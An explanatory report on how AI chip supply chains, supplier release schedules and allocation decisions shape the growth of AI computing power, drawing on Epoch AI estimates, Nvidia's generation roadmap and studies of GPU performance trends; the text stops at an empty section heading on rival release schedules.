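# How chip suppliers' release schedules and allocation decisions affect the pace of AI progress

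## How AI chips get from designers to AI developers

AI accelerators are processors built for the calculations used in AI. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, each need tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A few companies design these chips, one company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and demand exceeds supply. Leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer by the research group Epoch AI.

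AI chips are scarce, so three decisions by their suppliers could affect how fast AI advances and who can compete. Suppliers decide when to release each new generation of chip. They also decide which buyers receive scarce chips, how many and how soon. Finally, some suppliers choose which cloud companies or AI developers to work with in designing chips that those companies will use. These decisions take effect through a long chain of manufacturers, assemblers and data center landlords, and a change at one end takes months to reach the other.

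### What accelerators do, and what developers use them for

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers together. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with simpler operations in between. Each multiplication breaks down into many small, independent calculations, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do them in parallel. A general-purpose processor can do far fewer at a time. Google's first TPU ran neural networks at 29 times the speed of a general-purpose processor and with 80 times the energy efficiency, according to a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson that Peake cites.

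AI developers use the capacity of accelerators, which the industry calls "compute", in three ways. They first run research experiments, in which they try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they won't release. A final training run then produces the model they release. Finally, they run the finished model to answer users, which is called inference.

Final training runs use a small part of AI developers' research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of this spending that went to final runs at three companies. At OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, the share was 9.6%. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Final runs' share of the operations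 performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips that run experiments sit idle more often than chips on a final run.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. If the 2024 ratio still held that year, final training runs used only about a twentieth of the company's compute. A developer short of chips can therefore protect its next big training run fairly easily, by giving less compute to customers or to the experiments that would have improved the model after it.

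### One chip's route

Nvidia, for example, designs an accelerator and sends the design to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which also manufactures chips for AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with the help of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer is then cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

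A logic die needs fast access to data to be useful for AI, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies this memory, which is now the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024.

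TSMC then joins the logic die and the memory stacks using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the leading form of advanced packaging. CoWoS places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which carries far more connections over shorter distances than ordinary packaging can. An accelerator needs both memory and packaging, so a shortage of either limits output even when logic dies are plentiful.

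In its estimates of component supply, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them with memory about 8 weeks before. The designer must therefore obtain the memory at least 8 weeks before the chip ships. Epoch AI treats all of these lags as uncertain ranges. On its central figures, a chip that shipped at the start of January 2025 contains a logic die from September 2024. If a supplier sees demand jump in March and gets extra wafers started at once, it can ship the resulting chips in about July, provided that TSMC and the memory makers have spare capacity. The 16 weeks exclude the design work, which happens before fabrication.

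After a chip ships, it usually goes to a server maker, which builds it into a machine with processors, networking and cooling. In Nvidia's current products, that machine is often a whole cabinet, such as the NVL72, with links so fast that its accelerators work almost as one computer. The server maker delivers the cabinet to a cloud company, which installs it in a data center. Installation alone can take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI. The data center also needs enough electricity. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center as a whole draws roughly twice what its accelerators do.

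An AI developer can rent the chip only after this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which models OpenAI's capacity, assumes several months between Nvidia's sale of the chips and their availability to OpenAI. With the 16 weeks of manufacturing, the route from logic die to useful work takes half a year or more. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that a large installation creates value only if its operator can keep the entire system working efficiently, which now depends on networking, memory, cooling and software as well as chip speed.

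### The suppliers

Nvidia is by far the largest AI chip designer. It is a merchant supplier, meaning that it sells accelerators to other companies. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped a total of roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93%, of that revenue.

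The buyers of those data center products fall into two groups, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, spent $60.1 billion. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises spent $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue, which suggests how far ahead a supplier of this size has to commit.

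AMD, the other important American merchant supplier, sells Instinct accelerators. It is much smaller, and disclosed just over $5 billion of Instinct revenue for 2024.

Google and Amazon design custom accelerators, mainly for their own data centers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the different ways they divide the work with outside firms. Google decides the overall architecture of its TPU, and Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

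Amazon keeps more of the work in-house, through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought, and uses the design firms Marvell and Alchip for part of it. The savings can be considerable. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000 (cited in You et al.). Nvidia's H100 sells for more than $20,000 and has about one and a half times the peak speed. A good part of the gap between Amazon's cost and Nvidia's price is Nvidia's profit.

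Huawei, the fifth designer, makes the Ascend series for the Chinese market. US export controls have restricted its access to TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

### Adding up different chips

A Trainium2 and a Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, differ so much in speed that a plain count of chips says little. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), with the Nvidia H100 of 2022 as the unit:

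H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, or 16-bit operations if it doesn't support 8-bit. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. A million Trainium2 chips count as roughly 670,000 H100e.

Peak speed overstates the speed that developers get, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of peak. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Each H800 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The job would take 12 days at full speed, 33 days at 35% of peak, and 78 days at 15%.

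Chips lose different fractions of their peak speed in use, so comparing them by peak speed is inaccurate. The H800 counts as one full H100e because its peak speed matches the H100's, but it does less work because its memory and its links to other chips are slower. Denain and Wu lowered their utilization assumption for this reason.

The error also changes over time because newer designs improve memory and communication faster than raw arithmetic. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So H100e works well enough for totals and for comparing chips of similar design, but it is a poor guide to how much inference capacity a new generation adds, and can miss nearly half of the growth.

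### Chips sold, chips owned, chips used

Three different counts go by the name of "how much compute there is", and the gaps between them are large.

Sales figures come mostly from suppliers' revenue. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, so these figures include chips on their way to a data center or waiting there to be installed. They exclude suppliers' unsold inventory.

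OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a neocloud, one of the newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators), and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. An Nvidia chip that OpenAI uses may therefore be counted in Nvidia's sales to a server maker and in Oracle's fleet, but not among OpenAI's assets. Custom chips may never be sold to another company. For example, Amazon designed and owns the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses at two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi.

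Use is the count that bears most directly on AI progress, and it is the hardest to establish. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) works instead from electrical power, spending and what is known of large data centers. The results for December 2025 cover research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e, median) | 90% range |
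|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are widest for the laboratories inside Google and Meta. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also need it for search, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI doubts that their frontier laboratories get even half of that compute.

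A supplier's choice of buyer only partly determines which AI developers get to use its chips. Nvidia can decide how many chips Microsoft or Oracle receives, but the cloud company then decides which developers can use them. Companies sometimes rent chips to their competitors. For example, SpaceX, which trains its own frontier models, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

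## How chip supply sets the growth of AI computing power

The world's stock of AI compute grows when suppliers ship more accelerators, and also when the accelerators they ship get faster. At any moment it is a sum over generations of chips:

compute stock = sum over generations of (chips installed × performance per chip) − capacity retired

A developer's compute is its share of this stock, so its growth over a year is the product of two factors:

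growth in a developer's compute = growth in the compute stock × growth in the developer's share

If the total stock of AI computing power triples in a year and one developer's share of it rises from 6% to 9%, that developer's compute grows 4.5-fold (3 × 1.5). Release schedules mainly affect the growth of the total stock, since a faster chip lets the same factories add more capacity. Allocation decisions affect each developer's share, which can rise only if other buyers' shares fall.

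### More chips or faster chips

Nvidia shipped about as many AI GPUs in the third quarter of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates about 1.03 million, compared with 1.07 million a year earlier. But the total computing power of those shipments nearly tripled, from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of the increase came from Blackwell GPUs, which count as about 2.5 H100e each and had replaced most of the H100s. Some of it came from the near-disappearance of the H20, a slowed-down GPU for the Chinese market that counts as only 0.15 H100e and had made up one in four of the chips shipped in the 2024 quarter.

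Retirements matter much less, at least for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of these figures, doesn't subtract retired chips, because recent chips make up most of a stock that grows this fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a typical Nvidia chip's lifespan at three to six years. If the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old hold only 4% of all the capacity ever sold. Retirements would matter more if the stock grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, because those older chips would then hold 30% of the total.

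### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI mostly measures additions, meaning the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI connects the 2023 surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100. Nvidia's shipments alone rose from the equivalent of about 77,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 a year later, as quarterly sales of the H100 itself rose from 32,000 to 422,000 chips. Because the H100 and the new demand arrived together, these figures can't show how much of the surge each of them caused.

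A bad year for chip suppliers slows the growth of AI computing power but comes nowhere near stopping it, because the stock of chips doesn't have to grow at the same rate as annual sales. The stock, measured by total sales to date, roughly tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so suppliers sold about 13 million that year. If they sold 13 million again in 2026, the stock would still grow by two thirds. If they sold 2.5 times as many, it would grow to about 2.7 times its size.

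Epoch AI has published several other growth rates, and they are easy to mix up:

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3× |
| Quarterly additions, fitted with one trend | Since 2022 | 3.3× (90% interval 2.7–4.1×) |
| Quarterly additions | 2023 | About 6× |
| Quarterly additions | Since 2024 | About 2.5× |
| Total stock | 2025 | About 3× |

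Epoch AI got the 3.3× figure, a doubling every seven months, by fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022. This averages the surge of 2023 with the slower years that followed. The 2.5× figure lies just outside the trend's 90% interval, but the two figures are compatible because the interval only describes uncertainty about a constant growth rate, and growth since 2022 wasn't constant. The 2.3× figure covers only Nvidia and starts several years before the surge.

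The choice of growth rate matters a good deal for forecasts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) used 3.4 times a year, one of the higher estimates, to project the world's inference capacity to 2032. Over six years, that rate multiplies capacity about 1,500-fold, compared with about 240-fold at 2.5 times a year. For the next few years, 2.5 looks like the better starting point because the conditions of 2023 are unlikely to recur now that the base of computing power is so large.

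Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it wasn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, Blackwell's successor, but hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

Growth in computing power can be expected to slow late in a chip generation, because performance per chip stands still and only the number of chips can grow. When a faster chip arrives, the amount of computing power added each quarter jumps. In the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell first shipped in volume, the computing power of Nvidia's shipments rose by about 49% over the previous quarter, after rising by about 20% in each of the two quarters before. Blackwell GPUs made up only a sixth of the chips shipped that quarter but supplied two fifths of the computing power. Measurements of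 growth will therefore tend to show a slowdown just before a new generation and an acceleration just after it.

### How reliable the estimates are

Chip suppliers rarely disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting the company's quarterly AI computing revenue among GPU models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then dividing each model's revenue by its estimated price. For most chips, the 90% interval runs from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

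One good check on the Nvidia figures comes from Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, who said it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and its update, the H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Because it overcounts the older chips and undercounts the newer ones, it probably makes growth in 2025 look a little slower than it was. If the uncounted Blackwells were as fast as the rest, they would add more than a million H100 equivalents.

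The estimates for custom chips are weaker. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after a disclosure from Amazon, according to its *Changelog*. That removed roughly 740,000 H100e, a large correction for Amazon but less than 4% of the world total. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, because it concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than assumed. The timing of a supplier's switch to a new generation can affect these estimates more than the number of chips.

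These figures count all chips sold, including some that aren't yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take two. A constant lag reduces the stock of running chips but doesn't change its growth rate. Production delays have the same effect. If the whole industry's output slips by a quarter while growing 2.5 times a year, the stock at any later date is about a fifth smaller than it would have been.

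### OpenAI's growth

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023. Their power draw tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year and had reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years.

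The conversion assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, after some delay. Over the two years, power grew about 9.5-fold and computing power per watt grew about 1.8-fold as OpenAI added Blackwell chips, so total computing power grew about 17-fold. The split between the two factors is rough because the 0.2 GW figure is rounded. The estimates also assume that OpenAI's power figures cover only computing equipment. If those figures include cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI's computing power was up to 30% smaller than estimated. The estimates also leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could add about 25%.

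Most of the growth in OpenAI's compute in 2025 came from the expansion of the whole industry. Its compute grew about 4.5-fold, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled and OpenAI's share of that stock grew about 1.5-fold. If its share had stayed the same, OpenAI would have finished the year with about 1.2 million H100e instead of 1.7 million.

Its share probably kept growing in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 amount. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster, roughly quadrupling each year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Hyperscalers' capital spending, which pays for much of the world's new capacity, grew by about 70% in 2025, and the companies told investors to expect similar growth in 2026.

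### When the headroom runs out

A developer can't outgrow the stock forever, because its share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and works through what happens if they keep gaining. Suppose the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

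share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

After two and a half years they hold about 41%, double their starting share. After five years they hold 84%, and within another year they would need more compute than exists.

The result is sensitive to both growth rates. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, the recent pace of additions, and the two developers still quadruple their computing power each year, they pass 80% in three years instead of five. If they only triple it each year while the stock grows at that pace, they need more than seven years. The two developers also have less room to increase their share if other frontier developers are growing as fast. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag. If their combined share rose by a third each year, they would hold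 the entire stock in a little over three years.

In practice, developers would hit the limit well before 100%. Cloud companies have committed much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and Google and Meta earn a great deal from the compute they use for advertising. A developer that wants such capacity has to outbid its current user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. GPU rental prices rose about 30% that year, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

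Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI chips, total chip output limits their combined growth. One of them could still grow faster than the total stock, but only by taking chips from another. For all of them to keep growing fourfold, the whole industry would have to grow fourfold. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that speedup, computing power would still grow, since even flat spending adds to the stock for years, but the leaders would lose the extra growth they have gained from a rising share.

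### Concentrating or spreading the same chips

Allocation can change what developers can train even when the total number of chips stays the same. Suppose there are a million H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and that training runs achieve 30% of that peak and last 90 days.

| How the million chips are divided | Largest possible run (operations) | Time to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
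|---|---|---|
| One developer has all of them | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 20 days |
| Ten developers have 100,000 each | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 195 days |

The total number of operations in 90 days is the same in both cases, but the largest single run is ten times as big in the first. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the figure used in the last column. A developer with all the chips could train such a model in under three weeks and use the rest of the quarter for other work. If ten developers split the chips, none could finish such a model in 90 days, though all ten could train smaller models and try different ideas. Which division produces faster progress depends on how much capability a larger run adds.

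The real advantage in the example would be less than tenfold, because a run on a million chips loses more time to communication than a run on 100,000. Having the chips in one place also helps. The largest AI data center held about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year and somewhat faster than the recent growth of the world's stock.

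The compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI computing power grows only 2.5 to 3 times a year, so developers have to give their largest runs a growing share of the world's chips or let them run for longer, and they can't do either indefinitely.

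## What each new chip generation adds, and why the interval shrank

Nvidia used to introduce a new GPU architecture, the basic design behind a family of chips, about every two years. The Hindu lists Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. In May 2024 Jensen Huang told investors that the company was now on a "one-year rhythm". He promised new processors, network cards and switches as well as new GPUs, according to Manufacturing Dive. The yearly schedule had first appeared in an Nvidia financial presentation in October 2023, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. In June 2024 Huang named the next two products, Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026 (King and Savov, 2024).

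The roadmap now runs to 2028. This table combines The Next Platform's account of it with die counts from Sun, who compiled a comparison of Nvidia's GPUs:

| Year | GPU | New architecture? | Logic dies per GPU | GPUs linked as one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hopper (H100) | Yes | 1 | 8 |
| 2024 | Blackwell (B200) | Yes | 2 | 72 |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra (B300) | No | 2 | 72 |
| 2026 | Rubin | Yes | 2 | 72 |
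| 2027 (planned) | Rubin Ultra | No | 4 | 144 |
| 2028 (planned) | Feynman | Yes | Not announced | Up to 1,152 |

Rubin arrived in the promised year. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it brought in $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia said in November that its roadmap was on track, although Shilov had mentioned rumors that the new 144-GPU racks would slip to 2028 (2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

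New architectures still come about two years apart. The H100 first sold in volume in late 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in the autumn of 2026. In 2024, Nvidia added a major product for the years in between, based on the existing architecture. This was only partly new, because Nvidia had long sold improved versions of its chips between architectures. It doubled the memory of its V100 in 2018, for example, and gave Hopper more memory in the H200.

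Blackwell Ultra, one such refresh, has the same two-die layout and manufacturing process as Blackwell, but it performs 4-bit arithmetic about 1.5 times as fast and has 270 gigabytes of memory instead of 192. Its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are essentially unchanged, so it adds no computing power when measured in H100e. Nvidia also cut most of the hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI doesn't.

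### Where the gains come from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a decade of progress in a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference. As Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, describes it, Dally argued that engineers once relied on ever smaller and faster circuits but now have to invent new ingredients for each processor. The slides, Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), put the gain in a single chip's peak inference speed at 1,000-fold in ten years:

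16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

Smaller number formats contributed the most. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Complex instructions let a chip multiply two small grids of numbers with one command, which avoids the overhead of a separate command for each multiplication. Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, doubles the peak speed, but only if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. Many AI models don't meet that condition.

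A later version of the slides, published by the National Academies, extends the chart to Blackwell and raises the total to 5,000-fold. The number-format factor goes from 16 to 32 and the process factor from 2.5 to 3, and a new factor of 2 appears for die size. Dividing the new factors by the old ones gives the contribution of the Blackwell generation alone:

2 (4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers) × 2 (two dies instead of one) × 1.2 (manufacturing process) = 4.8

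The manufacturing process, which drove most of the progress in computer chips for decades, made Blackwell only about 20% faster. Adding a second die doubled the speed, but it also doubled the silicon in each GPU and required a larger package, so the same supply of wafers makes fewer GPUs. Nvidia couldn't make one bigger die instead because Hopper's was already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once.

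Rubin gained more than Blackwell did from its manufacturing process. TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, while Blackwell uses an improved version of Hopper's process. Nvidia fits 336 billion transistors on Rubin's two dies, 62% more than the 208 billion on Blackwell's. Rubin Ultra will go back to adding silicon, with four Rubin dies in each GPU.

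Dally's breakdown covers peak arithmetic speed, so it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which determine how much of that peak a developer can use. Rubin uses a new generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, and Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, about 2.4 times Blackwell's. Its links to other GPUs carry 3 terabytes per second, up from 1.8. When Nvidia launched Rubin, it gave higher figures of 22 terabytes per second for memory and 3.6 for the links.

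Linking more GPUs helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which have many specialized parts and use only a few of them for each word. The parts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs constantly exchange data. Inside an NVL72 cabinet, all 72 GPUs can exchange this data over fast links. With Hopper, a model that needed more than eight GPUs usually had to send some of it over a slower network.

### One generation, measured in different ways

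A generation's gain depends heavily on which number formats one compares. The table gives peak speeds in petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second). "Dense" means without sparsity, and the Blackwell figures are for the version in NVL72 cabinets.

| Format | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit, dense | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit, dense | Not supported | 10 | 35 |
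| Fastest format, with sparsity | 4 (8-bit) | 20 (4-bit) | 50 (4-bit) |

Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. It is five times as fast when each chip uses its fastest format, because Blackwell's is 4-bit and the H100's is 8-bit. A developer gets that extra doubling only if its model still works well with 4-bit numbers.

Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell in 16-bit arithmetic, about the same as the increase in transistors. It is 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic because Nvidia devoted much more of the chip to low precision. Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain for inference, but this compares Blackwell's dense speed of 10 petaflops with a Rubin speed of 50 petaflops that Nvidia labels as sparse in its specifications. With sparsity on both chips, the gain is 2.5-fold. The practical gain could be larger, because Rubin's hardware compresses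 data as it runs, which may make its version of sparsity easier to use than older ones.

Nvidia also says that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell and cut the cost of inference by up to 90%. The training claim is plausible, since a fourfold reduction is only slightly more than the 3.5-fold gain in arithmetic speed, and Rubin also has faster memory and links. But it is a projection for one very large model, and the inference claim is for a workload that suits Rubin especially well.

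By Epoch AI's formula, which uses 8-bit speed, one Rubin counts as about 8.8 H100e and one Blackwell as 2.5. If Nvidia ships the same number of GPUs after the switch to Rubin, the computing power of its shipments will grow 3.5-fold. A developer that still trains in 16-bit arithmetic would see less than half of that increase.

### The long-run rate of progress

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the trend over a much longer period. The researchers, at MIT's FutureTech group, collected the specifications of 102 data center GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. For each property, such as speed or memory size, they fitted an exponential curve:

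Y = α × e^(βt), so that the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β

Here Y is the property, t is the year, and α and β are constants that the fit determines. They did this for all 102 GPUs and again for only the fastest GPU of each year:

| Property | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Doubling time, fastest GPU each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FP16) | 62% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
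| 32-bit speed (FP32) | 51% | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years | 8.45 years |

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. The ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth rose by about a third each year, so chips increasingly have to wait for data. This is one reason the large increase in bandwidth from Blackwell to Rubin matters.

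Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", Nvidia's popular account of its own progress, for mixing number formats. In 2024 Huang claimed a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on Blackwell. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the Blackwell figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. In dense 16-bit arithmetic the gain was about 130-fold. Going from 16 to 4 bits multiplied that by 4, and sparsity doubled it again.

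The criticism is fair, particularly for forecasts, because Nvidia has already gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers and can halve the number of bits only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Still, developers who could use the smaller formats did benefit from them. The MIT estimates also mix formats to some extent. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the older chips. This makes sense, because those chips ran 16-bit work at that speed, but it means the 1.43-year doubling time includes a one-time gain from the new format.

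Earlier studies by Epoch AI found much slower progress, with 16-bit speed growing 36% a year. Epoch covered about 170 devices from many suppliers and analyzed Tensor Cores, Nvidia's specialized circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, separately from ordinary circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined both in one trend, so their estimate includes the jump in 2017 when Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. Their estimate better describes past progress in the chips most AI developers have used, but Epoch's may be a better guide to future progress if nothing like Tensor Cores comes along again.

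At the MIT rate, 16-bit speed should grow 2.6-fold in two years. Blackwell came close with a 2.5-fold gain, but Rubin's 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold while its 8-bit speed rose 3.5-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues assumed that 8-bit and 4-bit speeds rise in proportion to 16-bit speed, and Rubin breaks that pattern. They doubt the trends will continue at the same rates, because smaller number formats and extra dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

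### What a dollar buys

Computing speed per dollar at 16-bit precision grew by 41% a year, doubling about every two years. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, so its hardware costs may have fallen more slowly than the 41% figure suggests.

These price trends are less certain than the speed trends. Nvidia doesn't usually publish official prices for its best data center GPUs, and large buyers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. The prices also aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real improvement was somewhat faster.

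Price trends give a rough estimate of how much of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips. If a dollar buys 1.41 times as much computing power each year, constant spending would add 1.41 times as much each year as the year before. The amount actually added has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To explain the rest, spending would have to grow about 80% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.8), which is close to the 70% growth in hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025. On these figures, higher spending has contributed more than better chips, though the comparison combines an 18-year trend in 16-bit speed with recent growth in 8-bit speed.

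A shorter interval between releases doesn't by itself make chips improve faster. Suppose chips improve 2.6-fold every two years and a supplier sells the same number each year. With a release every two years, buyers get chips of speed 1 in both years, for a total of 2. With a release every year, they get chips of speed 1 and then 1.6, for a total of 2.6. That is about 30% more computing power over the two years, but the long-run growth rate is the same. It would rise only if the yearly schedule also led engineers to find improvements sooner. A yearly release doesn't always bring the 30% gain either. Blackwell Ultra, for example, added no speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

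### How often rivals release chips

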